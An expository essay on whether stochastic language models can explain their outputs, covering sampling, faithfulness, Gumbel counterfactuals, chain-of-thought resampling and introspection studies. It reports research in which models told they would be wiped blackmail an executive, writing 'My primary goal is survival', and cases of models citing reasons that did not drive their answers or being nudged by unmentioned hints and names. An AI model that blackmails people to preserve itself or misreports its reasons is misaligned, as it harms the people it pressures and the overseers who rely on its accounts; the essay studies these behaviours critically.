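# Can Stochastic Generative Models Give Rational Explanations of Their Outputs?

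## What a rational explanation of a machine's output would be

A generative model is a computer program that defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, such as texts or images, and draws one at random. Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and it will nearly always give reasons, usually fluent ones. Engineers can also score parts of the input for their influence on the output, look inside the network, or rebuild the answer from facts and rules. Whether any of this amounts to a rational explanation depends on what people want from an explanation, and they want at least two different things.

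### Written rules and learned weights

An ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote. If a clinic's software flags every patient whose blood pressure is above 140, a programmer typed that 140, and anyone who wonders why the software flagged a particular patient can find the line. A language model instead turns an input into an output using numbers called weights, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Nobody sets the weights by hand, so there is no equivalent line to find. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text.

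The trained model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The answer is therefore one random draw from all the answers the model could have given.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, call the process by which a model produces text stochastic, meaning that it involves chance, as a coin toss does. In an example they take from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon, and it answers "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most likely continuation of the question, given the text the model learned from. On their account, the model produces reasons the same way. People often write "because" followed by certain kinds of clause,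 and a model trained on their writing does too.

Symbolic systems, the older branch of artificial intelligence, store facts and rules in a form a person can read and reach conclusions by applying the rules to the facts. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts SOAR, a symbolic model of human cognition from the 1980s that stores and manipulates symbols in its memory, with language models, which represent information as vectors (lists of numbers). MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-coded rules that contributed to a diagnosis.

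### Two questions in one "why"

Doctors would like the same from a language model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave models short patient descriptions based on a public heart-disease dataset. One patient is a man between 40 and 50 with non-anginal chest pain, meaning pain without the usual signs of a heart short of blood. His ST segment, a stretch of the electrocardiogram trace, is flat at peak exercise. His other results are reassuring: normal blood pressure, cholesterol, fasting blood sugar and resting electrocardiogram, and no angina when he exercises. In the paper's example, a model answered that he did not have heart disease. Suppose a model, on another draw, answers "heart disease", and his doctor asks why.

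She may want to know what made the machine produce those words. A good reply might then be that the model gave "heart disease" a probability of 60 per cent and the random draw selected it, and that the probability would have been 20 per cent if the ST segment had sloped upward (these figures are invented). This is a causal explanation, which identifies what in the input, the model or the random draw produced the output.

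Or she may want to know why she should believe it, in which case a good reply gives medical reasons. A flat ST slope can be a sign of poor blood supply to the heart muscle, and men in their forties run a higher risk than women or younger adults. This reply is a justification, an account of why the output is correct or reasonable, whatever produced it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites a similar distinction, in which an explanation answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and a justification answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" The two can overlap. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a formulation in which a justification may or may not work by explaining how the decision came about. For example, a worked sum both explains and justifies a person's answer if the person actually got the answer by doing the sum.

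Which of the two a machine owes people is a matter of dispute. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, insist on the causal kind. They complain that researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds explanation tools, too often pick explanations that look right to a human viewer, and so end up persuading people that a system is good when they should be making its mechanism more transparent. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, comes at it from the side of someone whom a bank has refused a loan. Formulas and weights are of little use to that person, he argues, and the legal right to an explanation should include a justification in terms of legal and social norms. The statutes leave room for the argument. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, grants people affected by certain high-risk systems "clear and meaningful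 explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. (Credit scoring itself falls under a separate directive.)

Górski is right that an account of the mechanism can be useless to the person it concerns. But a justification alone is too easy to produce. If a bank's model turned someone down because of her age, the bank could probably find a respectable reason in her file. If it owed her only that reason, she would never learn that she was turned down because of her age.

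### Reasons that favour, reasons that move, reasons that explain

Philosophers have studied the same ambiguity in explanations of human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason is a fact that favours an action. A motivating reason is the consideration a person acts on. An explanatory reason is whatever explains the action, even if it did not favour the action and the person never considered it.

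The entry gives two examples in which these differ. In the first, a corrupt Chancellor introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, but she introduces it only to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. In the second, Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. Her infidelity is his motivating reason, but it never happened, so it cannot favour anything. The fact that he believes it happened explains the killing.

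A justification of the heart diagnosis gives normative reasons, or rather their counterpart for beliefs, since the entry is mainly about action. A causal explanation gives explanatory reasons. Motivating reasons are harder to apply to a machine. A doctor who says "the flat ST segment worried me" is reporting what she had in mind, and although she may be mistaken or lying, there is a fact about what she had in mind. A language model produces a sentence of the same form, but nobody has settled whether anything in the model corresponds to having a consideration in mind. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a philosophical treatment of what AI outputs mean, leaves open whether a theory of explainable AI should borrow from theories of human motivating or explanatory reasons, or start afresh.

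A weaker reading is enough for most practical purposes. If the model's text cites the flat ST segment, that segment should have affected the output. An experimenter can test this without deciding whether the model has a mind. A model can fail the test and still be right about the patient, in which case it is in the same position as the Chancellor.

### Faithful and plausible

Researchers call this property faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reports what determined the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an explanation can have either property without the other.

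Górski's article gives a simple example of a faithful explanation of a bad decision. A credit system reports that the applicant's age, 55, contributed 40 per cent towards the refusal, and that he would have got the loan at 50 or younger. If that is true, the explanation succeeds, even though the decision may be unlawful discrimination. The applicant can contest the decision because the explanation is faithful.

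Mayne and colleagues give an example of a convincing but false explanation, taken from a set of moral dilemmas. A self-driving car can either hit a barrier, killing its four male passengers, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier, and both explained that a car should not actively steer into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, both models chose to swerve. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played some part, but the principle they cited cannot account for the reversal.

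Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a lay person may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical vocabulary, while a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. When a human specialist explains fluently why a solution works, listeners, even expert ones, take the fluency as a sign that she understands the subject. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) questions whether that inference carries over to machines. Floridi and colleagues describe how it goes wrong. A model asked why a car will not start on a cold morning will suggest a weak battery, as a mechanic would. Given an unusual set of symptoms, it may offer a wrong diagnosis in the same assured form, because in both cases it is producing a likely-sounding continuation.

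### Three tests

A rational explanation has to satisfy both of the doctor's questions, and it has to do so for her. That gives three tests.

The explanation must be faithful. If it names the flat ST segment, the flat ST segment must have helped to produce the answer.

The steps of a rational explanation must support its conclusion. In mathematics the steps can make the conclusion certain. In medicine support comes in degrees, and for this patient it is weak. *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering* (2025), a paper on preparing data tables with language models, includes sample records of two older men who, like this patient, had non-anginal pain and a flat ST slope. The 63-year-old also had angina during exercise and a depressed ST segment, yet his record is marked as free of heart disease, while the 58-year-old had neither and his is marked as heart disease.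 An explanation that went straight from the flat slope to the diagnosis would not adequately support its conclusion, even if it described the model perfectly.

Finally, a person must be able to follow the explanation and check it. A printout of every weight and multiplication would be entirely faithful, but no doctor could use it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the older literature, argues that whether a text is an explanation depends also on the situation and on the reader's knowledge, beliefs and goals, so it is not a property of the text itself. The doctor can look up whether a flat ST slope indicates disease, but she cannot tell from the model's paragraph whether the slope affected the model's output. To check that, someone has to run the model again on an altered description or look inside it.

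The kinds of answer she might receive are about quite different things. All the figures and rules in this table are invented.

| Kind of answer | What the doctor might receive | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Account of the draw | "Heart disease" had a probability of 60 per cent, and the draw fell on it | The machine |
| The model's own words | "The flat ST segment suggests reduced blood flow during exercise" | The patient, though readers take it as being about the machine too |
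| Scores for the inputs | Flat ST segment +0.30, male sex +0.10, non-anginal pain −0.15 | The machine |
| Circuit inside the network | Units that respond to "flat ST segment" raised the score of "heart disease" | The machine |
| Bayesian network (a graph of linked probabilities) | Given these findings, the chance of heart disease is 35 per cent | The patient |
| Facts and rules | Male, over 40, flat ST segment: by rule 12, suspect heart disease | The patient |
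| Machine-checked proof | The diagnosis follows from the clinic's written criteria | The patient, if the criteria are sound |

The last three rows also describe the machine, but only when the probabilities, rules or proof produced the answer. If a language model made the diagnosis and somebody consulted the rules afterwards, the rules may justify the diagnosis but did not cause it.

### Where researchers disagree

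Some researchers doubt that a language model can explain its outputs at all. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) contrasts symbolic AI, whose explicit rules allow clear explanations, with language models, whose explanations often come after the decision and may not reflect the process behind it. Douglas Lenat, who began the symbolic system Cyc, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus held that people should not trust an AI where mistakes have serious consequences unless it can show the reasoning that led to each answer and the sources of its evidence. VentureBeat's *How LLMs could benefit from a decades long symbolic AI project* reports that language models struggle with most such requirements, and that Lenat and Marcus proposed combining them with symbolic AI. Sarkar's *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) treats a model's stated reasons as simply more output.

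Others think the stated reasons carry real information. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models and found that language models acting as observers predicted a model's answers to altered cases better after reading its explanations, although between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every observer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people cannot report their own neural mechanisms either, and that we want them to give reasons that, if true, make sense of their answers. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a middle position, predicting that symbols will do less of the computing and become the interface through which people deal with AI systems.

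The two sides disagree partly about which question matters. The comparison with people is a fair defence of the claim that models can give justifications, but it doesn't answer the sceptics' complaint about causes. The prediction experiments address that complaint more directly, because the observers had to predict what the model would do with a different patient.

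## What random sampling does to the question "why this output?"

The doctor's patient got one of several answers that the model could have given. However the model interpreted his ST segment, the last step was a random draw that involved no medical reasoning. Anyone who explains the answer has to decide how to treat that draw.

### From scores to a draw

Before it writes a token, a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

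p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over all the tokens. T is the temperature, a setting that the model's operator can choose.

Suppose the model is about to answer whether the patient has heart disease and has only three possible tokens: "No" with a logit of 2, "Yes" with 1 and "Possibly" with 0 (all figures in this example are invented). At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens these to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The software samples at a temperature of 1 and draws "Yes".

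The network itself would be a poor substitute for the software that makes the draw, as Gu, De and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026). They told several of Google's Gemini models, 1,024 times each, to act as a security patrol and pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked server C in 70 per cent of the runs and server B in almost all the others. An attacker who noticed this could have attacked a neglected server and succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if the patrol had inspected all four equally often. If the model had added that it picked C at random, it would have explained the choice poorly, because C was the strong favourite before the software drew anything.

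### Can anyone explain a chance event?

"Yes" had a probability of only 0.24. The philosopher Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation was long the leading one, required an explanation to show that the event could have been expected, either with certainty or with high probability. By that standard nothing can explain the "Yes", since "No" was more likely. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, objects by describing a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black. He argues that it would be odd if we could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black, when the same mechanism produces both.

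Railton instead asks for the mechanism and the probability of the outcome, however small. His example is a uranium-238 atom that emits an alpha particle. Such atoms last 6.5 billion years on average, so decay in any given second is extremely unlikely. A full explanation derives the probability of decay from quantum theory, which allows the particle to escape through an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to get over. It then applies that probability to this atom and adds that the atom did decay.

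The "Yes" has an explanation of the same form. The network computed logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gave "Yes" a probability of 0.24, and random sampling selected "Yes". Railton considers such an explanation complete. In his view, anyone who demands a further reason why this possibility came true and not another is asking for "chances without chance".

The doctor may still be dissatisfied, because she wanted to know why the model answered "Yes" rather than "No". Miller reviewed more than 250 papers on how people explain things to each other and found that they typically ask why one thing happened rather than another.

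The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, gives a reason why the question "why this output rather than another?" may have no answer when the output is randomly sampled. To explain an event, he says, is to give information about its causal history. To explain why it happened rather than an alternative, we must cite something in that history that would have been missing if the alternative had happened. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and good philosophy doesn't explain the choice, since it would have been part of the history of a trip to any of them. A chance event also has a causal history, so it can be explained. But the history up to the random draw is the same whichever outcome occurs, so nothing in it explains why one occurred rather than the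 other. Lewis thinks this holds even when the likelier outcome occurs.

Philosophers have criticized this compromise from both sides. Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, argues that it is untenable because anyone who accepts explanations of chance events must also accept "rather than" explanations of them. *Indeterministic Explanation* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, questions the case for explaining chance events at all. It discusses the principle that whatever explains an outcome cannot also explain its absence. Explaining an output by the three logits violates this principle, since anyone explaining a "No" would have cited the same numbers. Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, replies to Lewis that a chance event can have a proper explanation and still, in a sense, happen for no reason.

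Elliott Sober holds instead that a theory of probabilities can explain why one outcome occurred rather than another only if it makes the first more probable than the second. On this view, the logits cannot explain why the doctor got "Yes" rather than "No", though they might explain why she got "Yes" rather than "Possibly".

This dispute matters less for a language model than one might expect. At a temperature of 1, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. If the flat ST segment raised the logit of "Yes" from 0 to 1, it raised the odds of "Yes" against "No" from about 1 to 7 to about 1 to 3. Lewis and Hitchcock could both accept that figure, and it is what the doctor needs to know how much the finding counted. They would disagree about whether it also explains the single "Yes" on her screen. Lewis seems to me to have the better argument, but only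 if the draw really is a matter of chance.

### The noise behind a token

In most deployed software, sampling isn't truly random. Samplers generally use a pseudorandom number generator, which computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed and the same logits, the software would pick "Yes" every time. Railton restricts his model to processes that are fundamentally random, such as radioactive decay, and denies that chance can explain a process that only looks random. So his account does not strictly cover a chatbot that samples this way. Lewis's obstacle doesn't apply either, because the history of a "Yes" differs from the history of a "No" in the numbers that the generator supplied.

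The Gumbel-max trick puts that difference into a usable form. The software draws a separate noise value for each token, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise must come from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Suppose the noise is −0.5 for "No", 1.2 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "Possibly". The totals are then 1.5, 2.2 and 0.1. The software picks "Yes" because its noise is 1.7 higher than that of "No", which more than makes up for its logit being 1 lower.

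Over many draws, each token wins exactly as often as it would under the softmax. To see why, suppose that the total for token i is x. Any rival j stays below x with probability exp(−exp(z_j − x)). Multiplying these probabilities for all the rivals, weighting by the probability density of x and integrating over every possible x gives

P(i wins) = ∫ exp(z_i − x) · exp(−S · exp(−x)) dx = exp(z_i) / S

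where S stands for Σ_j exp(z_j). That is the softmax at a temperature of 1. For any other temperature, the software first divides the logits by T.

The noise completes the causal explanation, so the doctor's "rather than" question now has an answer. The answer is of little use to her because the noise value, 1.2, is not a fact about her patient and gives her no reason to believe the diagnosis.

The trick is more useful for working out what the model would have answered if its logits had been different. If the noise stays the same and the logit of "No" rises from 2 to 3, its total becomes 2.5, which beats 2.2, and the model answers "No". *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) distinguishes replaying the noise, which shows what the altered model would have written on this occasion, from running the altered model again with new noise, which shows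 what it tends to write.

### Recovering noise that nobody kept

Usually nobody has recorded the noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text. At each position, they draw a total for the token that appeared from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of S, then draw totals for all the other tokens, allowing only values below that total. Subtracting the logits leaves a set of noise values that would have produced the observed token. Many such sets exist, so the counterfactual is a probability. If all we know is that the model drew "Yes" from the original logits, then raising "No" to 3 would have changed the answer to "No" with a probability of 0.53.

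Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to examine the side effects of editing a model. One edit changed the location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL, a small, old language model. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had put the Louvre in Paris and generated the counterfactual version of each. Only 54.6 per cent of the new versions put it in Rome, and other details changed along with the city. In one original sentence, Bernard le Gendre established the museum in Paris in 1308, but in the counterfactual, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Each token affects the ones after it, so a single changed word can change the rest of the sentence.

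However, finding noise that would have produced a text is no evidence that it did, because one can find such noise for practically any text. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) infers noise from essays written by students. It then replays that noise in a model told to write an essay that would earn a different mark, so that the improved essay stays close to the student's own. On essays by university students learning English, the rewritten versions scored 0.48 for similarity to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best of three rival methods scored 0.33. The method works fairly well even though no model generated the original essays.

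A sampler can also choose a token without Gumbel noise. It can divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and pick the token whose segment contains a single random number. This method gives the same probabilities as Gumbel noise but different counterfactuals. For a run that produced "Yes", the table shows the chance of each answer if the logit of "No" had been 3.

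| How the software draws | Still "Yes" | "No" | "Possibly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise for each token | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| One number, tokens in the order No, Yes, Possibly | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| One number, tokens in the order Yes, Possibly, No | 47% | 36% | 17% |

The last row is peculiar because raising the logit of "No" makes "Possibly" less likely overall, yet in 17 per cent of cases it turns a "Yes" into a "Possibly". Ravfogel and colleagues prefer Gumbel noise partly because it rules out such switches. They also rely on a theorem that if independent noise from one common distribution is added to each token's fixed score and the token with the highest total is chosen, only Gumbel noise yields the softmax probabilities. But they acknowledge that other mechanisms also avoid these switches and may give different counterfactuals.

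No number of ordinary runs could show which mechanism is right, because any given answer is equally likely under all of them. For a deployed model, somebody can look at the code. If the code draws a single random number, a counterfactual calculated with Gumbel noise describes a mechanism the model didn't use.

### Many runs in place of one

A one-token answer comes from one random draw. Many current models first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that influences the answer. It can run to thousands of tokens, each drawn at random, and any of those draws could have changed the reasoning that followed.

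*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain of thought is inadequate evidence of what drives a model's answer. Suppose a model writes that a job applicant is overqualified and then rejects him. A single transcript doesn't show whether that sentence led to the rejection or the model would have rejected him whatever it wrote at that point.

To address this, they cut the chain of thought just before a sentence and have the model write the rest again, 100 times in their main experiment. They then compare the final answers when the sentence is there with those when the model writes something different in its place. They measure the sentence's importance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the probability of each kind of answer without the sentence and q its probability with it. The divergence is zero if the sentence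 makes no difference.

A model often makes the deleted point again a few lines later, so deleting it seems to have little effect. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling wherever the idea reappears. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds this takes before the idea stops reappearing. A stricter measure of importance counts only the runs in which the idea never came back.

The researchers tried this on a scenario from Anthropic in which a model works as a company's email assistant. It reads emails showing that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, after writing sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." The researchers took 20 blackmailing runs from each of four models. Sentences about survival were the easiest to remove, taking between one and four rounds, and removing them hardly affected the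 outcome. The divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, where a shift from 50 to 54 per cent in a two-way choice gives about 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. On the simpler measure, which ignores repetition, all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important.

A model's stated motive can thus have almost no effect on what it does. These models may still have tended to protect themselves, because the emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, and Macar and colleagues accept that the text may not show everything that goes on inside a model.

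Experiments by Macar and colleagues also call into question a popular way of testing reasoning, in which other researchers have inserted sentences of their own, such as a doubt about whether the plan is ethical. In the blackmail runs, these insertions had little effect on average. When Macar and colleagues instead selected doubts that the model itself had produced at the same point, blackmail fell much further, in some cases to nothing. If an inserted doubt changes nothing, that may show only that the model ignores text that doesn't fit.

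Resampling can also expose influences that a chain of thought never mentions. Macar and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions, each 100 times with a misleading hint (for example, that a professor thinks the answer is B) and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They put its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish 100 times. They then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the chain.

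The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", with which these models often begin to reconsider, appeared 30 per cent less often when the hint was present. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They think the model is really reasoning, with a slight bias at each step, rather than just justifying an answer it had settled on at the start. The gradual rise supports this view, although they had selected questions on which the hint worked and picked the transcripts by hand. If they are right, a reader who searches such a transcript for a single dishonest step may not find one.

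In their study of hiring, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for an IT job, with each résumé appearing under names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. The researchers used eight prompts for which the model's decision varied. They generated 500 chains of thought for every résumé and name, restarted each chain once from every sentence, and grouped the sentences by meaning to measure how each kind changed the chance of an interview. Sentences saying that the applicant's previous job was more senior strongly increased the chance of rejection. "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect, even though a rejection followed it 99 per cent of the time, because earlier sentences had already determined the decision.

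Models almost never mention an applicant's race or sex in such reasoning, but sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common for Black women than for White men, though the correlation was weak (0.25). On average, differences in the sentences that appeared accounted for 77.5 per cent of the gap in decisions between the two groups. The link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

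Suppose the model rejected a White man as overqualified. The sentence about seniority may well have caused his rejection, and if so, it faithfully explains that run. But the model might have written that sentence less often if the same résumé had carried another name, and nobody could find that out from his transcript alone. An auditor could find out by running the model thousands of times, but doing this for every decision would cost too much to be practical.

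### Turning the randomness off

An operator can also set the temperature to zero, which by convention means that the software always picks the token with the highest logit. The same prompt should then always give the same text, but in deployed systems it often doesn't. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. This changes the logits very slightly. If "No" and "Yes" have almost equal logits, the change can be enough to swap their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of operations, which usually slows the model down,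 but the output may still change if the operator updates the model between requests.

Perfect repeatability would not help the doctor much anyway. She could truthfully say that the model answered "Yes" rather than "No" because "Yes" had the higher logit. But if "Yes" led by only a thousandth of a point, she would be better off knowing that "No" was just as good a candidate, and she could not learn this from seeing the same answer every time.

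Image generators raise the same questions. A diffusion model, a common type, starts from a grid of random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt, to produce a picture. In some versions only the starting grid is random, while others add fresh noise along the way. Either way, a user who kept the seed can normally recreate the picture on the same system.

Suppose someone asks why the dog in a picture faces left. She can keep the seed, change a word of the prompt and see whether the dog turns round, which is like replaying the Gumbel noise. She can also keep the prompt and try a hundred seeds, as Macar and colleagues do with chains of thought. If the dog faces left in about half the pictures, the noise explains its direction, not the prompt. She will not learn much more than that, because the dog's direction depends on thousands of noise values at once, which would look like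 static to a person. The noise behind the "Yes" was easier to interpret because it was a single number that anyone could compare with the number for "No".

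## Reasons a model gives after its answer

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. The doctor types "Why?" under the model's "Yes", and within seconds the model writes a paragraph about blood flow and ST segments.

### What happens when someone asks "why?"

The software puts the whole conversation back through the network: the patient's description, the answer "Yes" and the doctor's question. The model then writes its explanation one sampled token at a time, as it wrote the answer.

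In a typical exchange from *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3-8B, a small model from Meta, a film review whose author complains that the film only hints at being a blast. The model labelled the review negative. When they asked which phrase had influenced it most, it picked "Alas, these are only hints." The choice is sensible, but a reader who knew nothing about the model could have made it too. In tests of three small models, the phrases the models picked often matched human judgement but did not fully reflect how the models reached their decisions.

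When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, that answer is already part of the model's input. In the invented example of the previous section, "Yes" had a probability of only 0.24. If the software had drawn "No" and the doctor had asked why, the model would probably have written equally fluent reasons for thinking the patient healthy. A fully faithful explanation would mention that the answer could easily have been different. Mayne and colleagues write that they never saw a model report such uncertainty, but they include a case that comes close. When GPT-5.2 had to choose between two car crashes that would each kill five people, it wrote that it had picked one arbitrarily.

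### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar concludes that the reasons a model gives after its answer are not an explanation. He starts from the usual meaning of "explanation" in explainable AI research, which is a report of something in the mechanism that produced the output, such as the training data, the weights or the activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes a text). He then points out that asking for an explanation merely runs the model again, producing a string of likely tokens that satisfies the request. He argues that this second run has no access to information about how the first one went. If so, he says, the explanation cannot reflect that process, "accurately or otherwise".

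He thinks asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help. The answer may be better reasoned, but the purported explanation still has no connection to the mechanism. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain.

His definition is narrow. If the flat ST segment raised the logit of "Yes", then "because the ST segment was flat" is a true causal statement, even though it doesn't mention the model's weights.

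The model runs again to produce its explanation, but the same weights process the same description both times, so a finding that pushed it towards "Yes" may well push it towards mentioning that finding. A nurse who has worked with a consultant for ten years can often say correctly why he ordered a scan, even though she has no access to his thoughts. Similarly, a model without access to how it reached its answer could still give a true explanation, by luck or good inference, though that explanation wouldn't be a report.

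In Sarkar's best-known example, lawyers in New York filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The episode shows that a confident reply can be dangerous, but the lawyers were asking about the law reports, not about the model's workings. Even a model with perfect knowledge of its own computation would have had to look in the databases to check whether the cases existed.

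Sarkar still sees a use for exoplanations. When a user asks "why?", a chatbot could warn that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does, not how the model arrived at it. Sarkar accepts that exoplanations can be used to build a justification for an answer, but he rejects them as causal explanations.

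### What the model can still reach

The premise about access is the one that matters most, and as a description of how current language models work it is wrong. Most of them are transformers. For every token it processes, each layer of a transformer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and the software normally keeps both in memory. When the model processes a later token, it computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the keys of the tokens so far. The weight that it gives to token j is

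w_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m / √d)

where q is the query, k_j is the key of token j, d is the length of the lists, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The model then adds together the values of all these tokens in proportion to their weights. So when it writes "because the ST segment was flat", it can draw on intermediate results from the run that produced "Yes", as well as on the words in the conversation.

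The random draw takes place outside the network, so this store has no record of the noise, and the model has only the token that was drawn. The store also lacks the last layer's output and the logits computed from it. A model could therefore have grounds for reporting that the ST segment counted heavily, but it has no stored record that "No" scored 2 and "Yes" scored 1.

Herrewijnen and colleagues nevertheless repeat Sarkar's premise, and it is fair to ask whether models use what they store. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested this by adding a pattern for a concept, such as death or love, to the activations of a Qwen model while it processed the opening of a conversation. They fixed the wording of that opening beforehand and removed the pattern before asking the model whether anyone had injected a concept, so it could detect the injection only through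 the stored keys and values. When they asked the question alone, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent with an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. When they also supplied a document on how a model might access what it had stored, the figures were 39.9 and 0.8 per cent.

That is enough to refute "impossible", but it gives little reason to trust the average explanation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that a model may detect that something is unusual without monitoring its own states, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does not count a report as introspective if the model could have inferred it from its own earlier text. The doctor's paragraph could easily fail that standard, since a model that reads "flat ST segment" and "Yes"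 needs only a little medical knowledge to connect them.

### Shoppers and stockings

People also explain their judgements after making them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that they may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind those judgements. In the best-known study, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings in a row and picked the rightmost pair as the best about four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the fabric, and none mentioned the position.

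Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own choices by judging what could plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would. These explanations tend to be right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is something like the chosen item's position in a row.

Researchers still disagree about how much the stocking study proves. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the original article's legacy mixed because psychologists cited it constantly but no research programme was continuing the work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who think the study discredits introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. For instance, a shopper may be right that one pair felt softer to her without knowing that its position made it feel that way.

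The comparison with people answers the argument that a model's reasons are all worthless because some are false. By that argument, doctors would have to stop giving reasons too. But a model's false reasons are still false, and when a colleague gives a reason, a doctor can also consider the colleague's record and the fact that he must answer for his mistakes.

A model's explanation is also easier to check than a person's. A doctor who sees the same patient twice, with one detail changed, will probably remember the first time. A model can assess a thousand versions of the patient, each in a new conversation, so there is less reason to take its explanation on trust.

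### Predicting the next case

Mayne and colleagues turned this kind of checking into a measurement, based on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. A model reads a case and gives an answer and an explanation. An observer, which is another language model, sees the case and the answer and predicts how the first model will answer a slightly different case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then compare the predictions with the first model's actual answer to the second case.

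How well an observer can predict a model in this way is called simulatability. The researchers report the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered, which they call normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the observers' accuracy with or without the explanation. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, accuracy rose from 70.37 to 81.19 per cent. That is 10.82 points out of a possible 29.63, so the normalized gain is 36.5 per cent. A score of 100 per cent would mean that the explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative score means that observers did better without them.

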